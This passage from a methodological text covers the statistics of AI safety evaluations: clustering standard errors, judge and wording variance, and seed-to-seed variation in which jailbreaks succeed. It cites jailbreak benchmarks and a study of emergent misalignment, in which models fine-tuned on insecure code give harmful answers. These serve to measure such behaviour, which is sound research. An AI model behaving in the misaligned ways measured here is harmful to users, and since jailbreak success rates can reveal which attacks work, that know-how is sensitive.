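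These are tests of ability, and the correlation among paraphrases of a harmful request could be higher or lower and may vary between models. An evaluator who wants to plan around ρ should measure it on the kind of prompts the evaluation will use.

### Choosing the cluster

Researchers can group prompts in many ways, such as by scenario, topic, language, author or length, and scores may correlate within all of these groupings, so correlation alone can't determine which one to use. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned the treatments. If they first sampled clusters and then units within them, the standard error should account for the clusters they didn't sample. If they sampled units directly at random, they don't need to adjust it, even if units in the same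 group resemble one another.

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 conversations at random from a deployed model's logs. Medical conversations will have results similar to one another, but a random draw includes them in roughly their true proportion, so the usual standard error is right. If the evaluator instead picks 50 scenarios and writes 20 paraphrases of each, they have made only 50 independent choices and should cluster the standard errors by scenario.

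In experiments, whether to cluster standard errors also depends on how items are assigned to conditions. An evaluator might compare two sets of standing instructions by assigning half the scenarios, with all their paraphrases, to one set and half to the other. The standard errors then need to be clustered by scenario, even if the prompts were drawn at random.

Economists disagree about how cautious to be when clustering. Cameron and Miller report a consensus for larger clusters, up to the point where there are too few of them, and consider it reasonable to try progressively broader groupings until the standard error stops changing much. Abadie and colleagues argue that unnecessary clustering can be harmful because it can make confidence intervals far too wide. A 2017 working paper of the same title by Abadie, Athey and colleagues illustrates this with a simulated population of 10 million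 units in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others. In a random sample of about 100,000 units, the clustered standard error was 0.100 and the unclustered one 0.004. Over 10,000 repetitions, intervals based on the unclustered standard error had the right coverage.

Evaluators can follow the advice of Abadie and colleagues more easily than most economists can, because they usually built the prompt set and know which choices were independent. For a public collection with no record of how the prompts were written, the broader grouping is the safer guess. Comparing standard errors with and without clustering won't show which grouping is right, because the scores contain no information about how the prompts were sampled.

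The right level of clustering also depends on the estimand. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, uses 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazard categories. It sends each seed to the model directly and again after transforming it with jailbreak attacks. If the claim is about those 11 categories, the sample includes all of them, so an average over both conditions needs standard errors clustered by seed. Generalizing to other hazards would mean treating the categories as a random factor and clustering by category, which leaves only 11 clusters.

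### Crossed clusters

Attack prompts often belong to two clusters at once. HarmBench includes 1,212 human-written jailbreak prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, covered in a later section). The average request appears in about 4 prompts and the average template in about 13. Two prompts may share a request or a template, and neither grouping is nested within the other.

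Clustering by request ignores the correlation among prompts from one template, and clustering by template ignores the correlation among prompts with the same request. Two-way clustering combines three variances, each the square of a clustered standard error:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{two-way}}=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{request}}+\operatorname{Var}_{\text{template}}-\operatorname{Var}_{\text{request and template}}$$

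The evaluator applies the formula three times, clustering by request, by template, and by combination of request and template. The evaluator then adds the first two variances and subtracts the third, because the first two both include every prompt's own squared deviation. If no combination occurs more than once, the third variance is the usual SE².

If scores correlate at 0.2 between prompts with the same request and at 0.3 between prompts with the same template, and the groups are equal in size, the design effect is about 1.6 for requests alone and 4.7 for templates alone. The combined design effect is 1.6 + 4.7 − 1, or 5.3, so the 1,212 prompts give about as much precision as 230 independent ones. Adding new requests to the same 91 templates could not raise that effective sample size above 91/0.3, or about 303. An evaluator who wants a precise average over attacks needs more templates.

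Cameron and Miller warn against clustering only on the combination of components, because with one prompt per combination this is the same as not clustering. They also cite trade data on 3,262 country pairs from 98 countries, where each observation combines two components, as a jailbreak prompt does. Two-way clustering gave standard errors 36% larger than one-way clustering and 230% larger than no clustering. In another of their examples, which groups workers by industry and by occupation, adding the second grouping made little difference.

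The method needs many clusters in both groupings, and its accuracy depends on whichever has fewer. The subtraction occasionally produces a negative variance, and one possible cause is having too few clusters in either grouping. The method also requires a record of which cluster each prompt belongs to in each grouping. MLCommons keeps secret which attacks it uses and which seeds it applies them to, to discourage developers from tuning models to the benchmark, so outsiders can't calculate a standard error that clusters by attack.

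### Few clusters

The clustered formula tends to understate the error when there are few clusters. It uses deviations from the sample average, which is calculated from the same clusters, so the deviations are smaller overall than those from the true average. With G equal clusters, the estimated variance is on average (G − 1)/G times the true variance. With a single cluster, such as Apollo Research's 10,000 runs of one simulated task in the previous section, the deviations add up to zero, so the clustered standard error would be zero.

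Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) corrects this bias, but a variance estimated from a few clusters is still noisy, and when the estimate happens to be low, the interval is too narrow. The standard remedy is to replace 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for 5 clusters, 2.26 for 10 and 2.01 for 50. If cluster averages follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval without either correction contains the true value only about 85% of the time with 5 clusters and 90% with 10.

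Cameron and Miller put the threshold for "few" between 20 and 50 clusters, depending on the situation, when clusters are about the same size. Very unequal sizes make the problem worse because one or two large clusters can dominate the estimate. In their later lecture slides, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), they caution that the problem can occur even with many clusters.

A common alternative is the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates what the test statistic would look like if there were no real difference. To compare two models on the same prompts, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

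1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt, and divide the average difference by its clustered standard error.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin and reverse the sign of all its differences on heads.
3. Recalculate the ratio, and repeat the coin tosses several thousand times.
4. Report the share of simulated ratios at least as far from zero as the real one. This is the p-value.

Reversing the signs of whole clusters preserves the correlation within them. But 5 clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern leaves the size of the ratio unchanged. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%, so no difference can be significant at the 5% level. Ten clusters allow 1,024 patterns, which lowers the minimum p-value to about 0.2%.

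*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap* (2023) describes one version of this bootstrap as the best performer among existing ones and discusses the cluster jackknife. The jackknife recalculates the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and derives the variance from how much the results vary. The paper cites theoretical work by Hansen suggesting that the jackknife is more conservative than the standard formula and generally more reliable. For a plain average over clusters of equal size, the jackknife gives exactly the same standard error as the formula with the G/(G − 1) correction, so it is mainly useful when cluster sizes differ.

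### Inferring clusters from the text

Public test sets often don't record which prompts were derived from one another. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) infer the clusters of related prompts from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They first checked 15 test sets, or categories within them, for clustering with the Hopkins statistic, which compares the distance from random points to the nearest prompt with the distance from prompts to their nearest neighbours. Prompts scattered at random give about 0.5, and tightly clustered ones approach 1.

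All 15 scored above 0.6. Three parts of HarmBench scored between 0.61 and 0.66. Four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that scans models for weaknesses, scored between 0.73 and 0.88. The lower values are weak evidence of dependence, because real prompts probably never fill the space of possible embeddings evenly.

The statistical model treats the number of clusters as unknown. For each candidate number, it groups the prompts by similarity, gives each cluster a single success rate, and checks how well those rates fit the language model's answers. The overall score is the average of the cluster rates, weighted towards the numbers of clusters that fit best. The test used the four Garak sets, which have 36 to 64 prompts each, with 25 answers per prompt from each of two 2.8-billion-parameter models. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor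 of 1.3 to 5.6. The method's average prediction errors on held-out prompts were 4% to 73% smaller than those of the baselines.

This removes the need for labels, and the clusters mostly matched those people had marked by hand. But the method assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate, which means they are perfectly correlated. The correlations implied by Miller's ratios were well below 1. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption. The method also gives each cluster equal weight, so a group of 20 near-duplicates counts as much as a single unusual prompt. This changes the estimand from an average over prompts to an average over kinds of prompt.

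The intervals also need careful interpretation. On attacks that try to make a model output control codes for a terminal, the ordinary estimate for the model Mamba was 31% (interval 22% to 40%), while the clustered model gave 26% (24% to 28%). Allowing for dependence normally widens an interval, but this one is narrower because it reflects uncertainty about the success rates of the clusters in the test set, not the chance that another test set would contain different clusters. With the hand-marked clusters, the estimate was 20%, which is outside the clustered model's interval.

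Another assumption is that prompts with similar text have dependent results. Two requests inside the same long role-play may have nearly identical embeddings even though the model responds to them differently, while translations of one request may have dissimilar embeddings if the embedding model was trained mainly on English. A single set of clusters also can't represent crossed requests and templates. For a collection without records, an evaluator could still use embeddings to find prompts that are likely related, check the groups by eye, and see how much using them changes an ordinary clustered standard error.

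## Prompt wording and the choice of judge

An evaluation usually uses the same judge and style of wording for every item, so its scores can't show how much a different judge or wording would change the result. To measure these effects, an evaluator has to vary the judge and the wording.

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is the standard way to do this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a test as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions that the evaluator might have used. A score is dependable only to the extent that it generalizes from that sample to the universe.

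A generalizability study varies several factors together and estimates the variance component of each. A decision study then calculates from those components how much error other designs would have, including designs that nobody has run, such as one with twice as many items and a single judge.

### The crossed model

Suppose an evaluator writes each of N items in V wordings, and each of M judges labels every item in every wording K times. The score of item i in wording v from judge m on repeat k is

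$$Y_{ivmk} = \mu + a_i + b_v + c_m + (ab)_{iv} + (ac)_{im} + (bc)_{vm} + e_{ivmk}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and the main effects a, b and c are how far an item, a wording or a judge moves the score on average. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (ac) is large if two judges are equally strict overall but disagree about which answers are unsafe. The residual e includes random noise and any three-way interaction.

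If the effects are independent, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×wording}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×judge}}}{NM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording×judge}}}{VM}+\frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{NVMK}$$

Each divisor is the number of separate draws of that effect in the design. Three judges provide three draws of strictness, however many items they label. Disagreement about particular items averages out over items as well as judges, because each new item brings new disagreements. The wording-by-judge term has no N in its divisor, because a judge who reads one version of the instructions unusually strictly does so for every item.

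The divisor of the last term is correct only if the K repeats are independent for every judge. When all the judges label the same K answers, the randomness of those answers is averaged over only NVK draws, and adding judges reduces only the judges' own noise.

An evaluation with one judge and one wording still produces a valid average, but it gives no estimate of the judge and wording terms. It also includes the item-by-judge variation in the item term. With several judges and wordings but K = 1, the three-way interaction cannot be separated from the noise.

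The formula applies to absolute claims, such as the claim that a compliance rate is below 5%. If two models are tested with the same wordings and judges, the main effects of wording and judge cancel in the difference between the models' scores, but any tendency of a judge or wording to favour one of the models remains.

### What the decomposition finds in safety labels

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, applies generalizability theory to language models. One of its demonstrations uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models each answered 36 requests, three from each of 12 hazard categories, and Messing dropped three of the 144 answers. Three judge models labelled each remaining answer as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judge's instructions and at three temperatures. Each judge repeated every combination of wording and temperature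 eight times, for a total of 50,760 labels.

Each item here is a request paired with an answer, and "wording" means the judge's instructions. The harmful requests never changed, so the results show how stable the labels are, but not whether the four models would have behaved differently if someone had rephrased the requests.

Messing attributes 43.9% of the variance to the item-by-judge interaction and less than 5% each to wording and temperature. These shares apply to the variance of a single label and can be very different for the average score.

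An example with round numbers shows how one turns into the other. The four larger components below are close to Messing's estimates, and the two 1% entries are illustrative values for components that Messing estimated to be very small. The main effect of wording was also very small, so the example sets it to zero. The design has 141 items, five wordings, three judges and eight repeats.

| Source | Share of one label's variance | Divisor | Share of the variance of the average |
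|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 22% | 141 | 23% |
| Judge | 1% | 3 | 50% |
| Item × judge | 44% | 423 | 16% |
| Item × wording | 4% | 705 | 1% |
| Wording × judge | 1% | 15 | 10% |
| Noise | 28% | 16,920 | 0.2% |

Differences in strictness between judges account for very little of the variance in single labels, but they are the largest source of error in the average because it covers only three judges. The item-by-judge interaction is large in single labels but is averaged over 423 draws. A list of variance shares is therefore hard to use for planning unless it states whether the shares refer to single labels or to the average.

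In this example, the judge and wording-by-judge terms together make up about 60% of the variance of the average, and neither shrinks with more items, so even an unlimited number of items would cut the standard error by only about 23%.

The AILuminate estimates rest on little data about disagreement. About 94% of labels were "safe", and the judges agreed unanimously on most items. Messing traces the decomposition to the roughly 6% of cases near the boundary (eight or nine of the 141 answers). The 141 answers also come from only 36 requests, and the statistical model has a term for hazard category but none for the request. If answers to the same request tend to get the same label, the item term is too small, as in the clustered designs of the previous section.

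The variance shares also depend on the scale. The figures above come from a model of the probability of a "safe" label. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the item-by-judge share of single-label variance rises from 44% to 87%. Messing keeps the probability scale because the projection formula requires variance components that add up on that scale, and warns against applying the percentages to tests with other base rates.

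### Why more data can make an interval worse

An interval that leaves out a source of variance becomes less reliable as the evaluator adds items, as the first section noted. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of items, while the error from the configuration (the choice of wording, judge and settings) stays the same size. The interval closes in on the score that this particular configuration would give, which differs from the average over configurations. Suppose that the omitted variance is 1.6 times the sampling variance at 2,000 items. If the errors are normal and the interval is otherwise correct, a nominal 95% interval then contains the average over configurations only 78% of the time. Holding the omitted variance constant gives the coverage at other sizes:

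| Items | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 94% |
| 500 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 53% |
| 32,000 | 30% |

A small evaluation can thus have nearly correct intervals for the wrong reason: the sampling error is large enough to hide the rest.

In a simulation with exaggerated effects of wording, judge and temperature, Messing found that coverage of the usual interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Sampling several wordings and adding a wording term raised coverage to about 52%. Doing the same for judges raised it to about 84%, and including temperature as well brought it to about the intended level. Accounting for one neglected source of variance is therefore not enough if others are of similar size.

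On real data, the correction helped by varying amounts. For AILuminate, Messing built an interval from each of 45 configurations and checked whether it contained the average over all 45. The usual intervals contained it 80% of the time and the corrected ones 93%. For ratings of how conservative 150 political texts were, the figures were 49% and 93%. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, both kinds reached 93%, because rewording the questions hardly changed the scores of two of the three models.

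### Half the variance or almost none

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects of wording. The study altered the questions in eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming without changing their meaning. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These results conflict less with the smaller effects than they seem to, because the studies changed different things and counted different variance terms.

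The *Brittlebench* alterations include paraphrases, typos, split and merged words, deleted stopwords, added personas or emotional phrases, and stray quotation marks or line breaks around the question. For each kind of change, Romanou and colleagues compared the worst result with the result on the unaltered test, averaging over six multiple-choice tests. Changes to words lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 percentage points. Stray characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 22 points, but Claude Opus 4.5's by less than 2. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and the open-weight models' scores by at most 1.2, but GPT-5's by 5.7. Messing's wordings were all paraphrases, the kind of change that lowered most models' scores the least in *Brittlebench*.

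The method of splitting the variance matters as much. Romanou and colleagues split it into variance between items and variance among the altered versions of each item, averaged over items. This treats versions as nested within items, so the second term combines the main effect of wording, which is the only part that shifts the whole score, with the item-by-wording interaction and the noise.

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in two wordings. In one case, it gets only questions 1 and 2 right in the first wording and only questions 3 and 4 right in the second, so it scores 50% in each wording. In the other case, it gets all four right in the first wording and none in the second, so its score falls from 100% to 0%. The nested method attributes 100% of the variance to wording in both cases, even though wording changes the overall score only in the second. Adding questions would average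 out the first kind of sensitivity but not the second.

In Messing's figures for MMLU, the main effect of wording is 0.5% of the variance of a single answer. The nested method would also include the terms for item-by-wording (7.6%), wording-by-model (1.5%) and noise (19.8%), which brings the total to about 29%. The change in definition alone raises the share attributed to wording almost sixtyfold, to a level not far from the figure for commercial models in *Brittlebench*.

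*Brittlebench* used one run for each combination of item and version, so an answer that would have changed on a rerun anyway can count as sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and call their share of variance an upper bound on the share due to changes in wording alone.

This inflation can be large. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, collected over a million verdicts from six judge models that chose the better of two answers. They measured each component as its contribution to the probability that two verdicts on the same item differ. In a control experiment, they used identical text for every wording, so the true wording component was zero. With two calls per wording, the ordinary estimate for a Qwen judge was 0.041. Averaging K calls leaves 1/K of the noise variance in each wording's average verdict, so the averages differ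 even if the wording has no effect. Subtracting an estimate of this remaining noise brought the result to −0.005.

The correction also reversed the order of two judges. A Qwen judge had looked more sensitive to wording than a Gemma judge (0.025 against 0.019), but most of its apparent sensitivity was noise, and after the correction it was less sensitive than Gemma (0.005 against 0.018).

Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeated calls. When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the noise component fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but the corrected wording component rose from 0.011 to 0.054. For example, a judge that prefers answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another will, at temperature zero, always choose A under the first wording and B under the second. The uncorrected estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it did not show this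 increase.

The *Brittlebench* percentages therefore overstate how much the choice of wording affects an average score. They are more relevant to someone who relies on single answers. They also matter for comparing models, because a single kind of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each result came from one run, so some of those changes may be chance swaps between closely matched models.

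### Which wordings count as the same task

When an evaluation uses only a few wordings, one of them can determine the estimated effect of wording. Messing used five for AILuminate and five for MMLU. Suppose four wordings each give a score of 80% and a fifth gives 70%. The standard deviation is zero for the first four and 4.5 points for all five. Neither figure is a good guide to a sixth wording. The projection formula doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that the five wordings are random draws from one population and that their effects are normally distributed.

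Whether to exclude an outlying prompt wording depends on why its scores differ. If the wording leads the model to answer in a form that the scoring program misreads, the evaluator should fix the scoring program. If people do phrase their questions that way, excluding the wording makes the model look more consistent than it is. An evaluator who sets the rule for acceptable wordings before seeing the scores is less likely to drop a wording just because its scores are inconvenient.

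The studies use different rules for deciding which wordings are equivalent. Messing counts wordings as equivalent if they share the task instruction, the output format and the style of reasoning and differ only in word choice and sentence structure. Romanou and colleagues accept any change that leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. In their checks with a judge model and three human annotators, 99.8% of the cases examined kept all the crucial information.

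That second rule requires an answer key, which many safety evaluations lack. A more aggressive tone may give the model a good reason to refuse even when the literal content of the request is unchanged. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) shows how much tone can matter when no answer is correct. The study put ten questions from a survey of values to 12 models and placed the answers on a map that researchers use to compare countries. Switching the instructions between neutral, friendly and combative tones moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between actual countries, and another by only 0.1. The variance component depends on whether the evaluator treats a combative question as another wording of the same item or as a different item.

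None of these sets is a random sample of the ways people write. Claude Opus 4.6 generated Messing's variants from an original instruction. They may resemble one another more than wordings by different researchers would, and Messing treats the resulting wording component as a lower bound. The *Brittlebench* set draws on alterations studied in earlier research, and the weight it gives stray quotation marks is unrelated to how often users type them.

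An evaluator who wants to treat wording as a random factor needs a population of wordings to sample from, such as the phrasings in a deployed model's logs. Without one, it is more honest to treat the chosen wordings as fixed and report the score for each. The range of scores then describes only the wordings tested.

### Fixed or random judges

Whether a decision study treats judges as fixed also changes its advice. Messing's projection treats them as fixed, so their average differences in strictness don't count as error, although the interactions do. On that basis, doubling the items was the best single improvement to the AILuminate design and would cut the variance by 38.7%. In the round-number example above, doubling the items cuts the variance by nearly the same amount, 40%, if the judge term is removed. If the term is kept, doubling the items cuts the variance by only 20%, while doubling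 the judges cuts it by 38%.

A developer who uses the same judge to track successive versions of a model can reasonably treat the judge as fixed, provided the report names it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe by any competent judge's standard has to count differences between judges as error.

A handful of commercial models is a poor sample of competent judges. In Messing's comparison of several three-judge panels, the item-by-judge share was 23.8% for the original panel, 28.3% for three models with public weights and 60.6% for three leading closed models. Because the share more than doubles depending on the panel, these estimates describe the panels tested better than they describe judges in general. Judges from the same developer, or trained on similar data, may also make the same mistakes, in which case dividing by M overstates how much information six of them provide.

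Averaging over judges can produce a number that fits none of them. In another demonstration, Messing asked three judges which of two political texts was more conservative. Depending on the configuration, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first text in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The overall average was 34%. In an earlier pilot, the judges had favoured whichever text came second, and Haiku chose it 92% of the time. Reordering the texts only partly solved the problem. Messing concludes that the remedy is to find out what is wrong with the scoring, because a wider interval can't fix it.

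### Agreement is not correctness

Variance components show how much judges differ, and none of them shows which judge is right. Raw agreement is a weak guide even to consistency when most labels are the same. Two judges who each label a random 6% of answers as unsafe agree on 89% of answers by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieve:

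$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two judges agree on 94% of answers, kappa is (0.94 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.47.

Labels can be wrong even when kappa is 1. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that judges can share a bias, such as a preference for the answer they see first. If every judge overstates the compliance rate by 3 points, the average of 20 judges is also 3 points too high, with a small standard error that doesn't reflect the bias. An evaluator can detect some biases by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. For example, reversing the order of two answers changes the verdict of a judge that strongly prefers whichever comes first. This kind of test would miss a shared misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous chemistry. To find that, the evaluator needs labels from people who know the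 subject.

Messing compared judges with people on 50 texts about state institutions, using nine human raters' decisions about which country each text favoured. A single configuration matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, and a combination of judges and temperatures matched it 80.2% of the time. The configurations' labels matched the majority every time on the third of texts where they disagreed least, but 54.6% of the time on the third where they disagreed most. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of which labels people should check, at least on this small set. These figures measure agreement with the majority view of nine people, who agreed with one another only moderately.

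More consistent verdicts aren't always better. When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of the Qwen judge, its votes tied more often once they had balanced the order of the answers. The rule for ties partly determined whether the lower temperature seemed to help or hurt accuracy. Breaking ties with a coin toss instead of abstaining shifted the estimated effect by 9.84 percentage points.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, treat the judge as something to evaluate alongside the model. The framework of Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, combines labels from people and from autograders (judge models) in one regression. An evaluator who suspects that an autograder is swayed by long answers could fit

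$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{unsafe}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{auto} + \beta_2\,\text{length} + \beta_3\,(\text{auto}\times\text{length})$$

where "auto" is 1 for the autograder and 0 for a person. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more readily the autograder labels an answer of average length as unsafe (if the evaluator centres length at zero), and β₃ measures whether length affects its labels more than people's. Adding a term for the model that wrote each answer lets the same regression compare models while adjusting for these differences.

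This approach suits the biases listed in the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, such as higher grades for models from the judge's own family and preferences for long answers or a certain style. A coefficient shows the direction of a bias and a possible cause, while a variance component would show only that judges differ. The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, which helps when human labels are scarce. The framework can reveal only differences between autograders and the human graders in the data, so β₃ will be close to zero if both mistake a long, cautious answer for a safe one.

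## Training seeds and separately trained models

The previous sections hold the model fixed and vary the items, answers, wording or judge. When a conclusion is about a training method, variation between training runs also counts as error.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a particular trained model, which it calls an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. Most published results about BERT, an early language model from Google, came from a small number of released artifacts, so it was hard to tell which results would hold for another model trained the same way. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

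All answers from one training run share that run's random variation. For a claim about the training procedure, they therefore form a single cluster, and the sample size is the number of runs.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained each of 12 open models with two seeds and collected over a million answers. For each seed, they compared the alignment scores (from 0 to 10) of a version trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the scores differed by 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. That 1.36-point gap between seeds is larger than the effect in Qwen3-235B with either seed (1.02 and 1.21). In three other models, the effect was statistically significant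 with only one of the two seeds.

### What a new seed changes

Researchers use the word "seed" for several kinds of randomness. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller dataset and includes most post-training.

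| What the evaluator varies | What stays the same | What the variation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The model | Randomness of its answers |
| Fine-tuning or post-training seed | The starting model, data and settings | Randomness of the later training |
| Pretraining seed | The data and settings | Randomness of the first stage of training |
| Checkpoint | The training run | Drift of the score during that run |

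Larsen varied only sampling seeds and temperature.

Training twice from the same seed can produce different models. Chang and colleagues, whose study of jailbreaks is the largest on this question, repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, data and initial weights. The resulting models still differed because computations on graphics processors are not exactly reproducible. The correlation in which jailbreaks worked was 0.844 among these three models, only slightly higher than the 0.814 among models from different seeds. Among models that shared a base model, it was 0.985. Rerunning pretraining therefore accounts for more of the difference between models than changing the seed does.

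Checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, take almost no extra compute to produce. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether checkpoints could stand in for separate training runs. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, and gave them tests of ability. Tests whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

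Checkpoints can thus help to identify noisy tests. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so ten of them provide less information than ten separate runs. During fine-tuning, checkpoints can also differ systematically. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 runs showed almost no misalignment up to step 8 of 40, then deteriorated sharply, so the spread between its checkpoints mostly reflects the amount of training.

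### Seeds within base models

Pretraining is expensive, so an evaluator is likely to have few base models and several post-training runs from each. Post-training seeds are then nested in base models. Suppose there are B base models with P post-training seeds each, so R = BP. The average score of the model from base model b and seed p is

$$\bar Y_{bp} = \mu + \beta_b + \pi_{bp}$$

Here μ is the average over all models that the procedure could produce, β_b is the shift due to the base model, and π_bp is the further shift due to the post-training seed. The design averages over B draws of the first shift and BP draws of the second. If the draws are independent, the variance due to training is

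$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{base}}}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}{BP}$$

This expression replaces the single training-run term, σ²_run/R, in the first section's formula, because that term is correct only if every run has its own base model. Extra post-training seeds reduce the second term but leave the first unchanged. An analysis that counts all BP models as independent divides the base-model variance by BP instead of B, which makes that term too small by a factor of P.

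### Which jailbreaks work

Chang and colleagues measured both components with 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filtering. For each recipe, they took three base models, each with a different pretraining seed, and safety-trained each one twice, changing only the post-training seed. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The judge model WildGuard labelled the refusals, and they used the labels to calculate each model's non-refusal rate on each prompt.

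For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of rates across prompts. Rates based on 20 answers are noisy, and this noise would lower the correlation even between identical models. They corrected for it by dividing the raw correlation r by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

The reliability ρ of a model's rates is the correlation between the rates in one half of its answers and those in the other half, adjusted to the full 20 answers.

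| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model (different post-training seeds) | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only (different pretraining seeds) | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as changing the data did. The judge might have exaggerated this by making the same mistakes on similar answers, so two authors labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. With their labels, the raw correlation was still 0.156 higher for pairs that shared a base model (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294).

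A list of attacks that succeed on one model describes that model better than it describes the training method. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that differed in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining seed. Even when one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same data.

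These comparisons hold the safety data fixed. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public sources, models that shared a base model but not safety data had a correlation of only 0.558. Nearly all of the drop came from prompts in the WildJailbreak collection, whose training examples were among those the team had removed. In this study, the pretraining run mattered more than the pretraining data, but not more than the safety data.

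### How often they work

The result is different for the average non-refusal rate. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of its variance across the 150 models to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. About half of the variation in how often models failed to refuse therefore came from repeating the same training. The 95% intervals are 12% to 70% for the recipe, 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed, too wide to establish which source is largest. The ranking also depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the shares were 23% for the recipe, 49% for the base model and 28% for the post-training seed.

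The post-training seed accounts for a fifth of the variance in the average, although it barely changes which prompts work. A new seed seems mainly to make a model slightly more or less likely to comply overall. A shift that affects all prompts equally changes the average but does not change a correlation across prompts.

The standard errors in an appendix to the study show what these components mean for a design. On the judge's scale, one model estimates the average for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. One base model with four post-training seeds gives 2.93 points. These two figures are enough to recover both components:

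$$\sigma^2_{\text{base}}+\sigma^2_{\text{post}} = 3.44^2 = 11.83, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{base}}+\tfrac14\sigma^2_{\text{post}} = 2.93^2 = 8.58$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ¾σ²_post = 3.25. The post-training variance is therefore 4.33 and the base-model variance is 7.50, so the standard deviations are 2.1 and 2.7 points. For two base models with one post-training seed each, the formula then gives √(11.83/2), or 2.43 points, which matches the published figure.

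| Base models | Post-training seeds for each | Models in total | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.69 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.99 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the study had only three base models per recipe. Without new base models, the standard error could never fall below 2.7 points.

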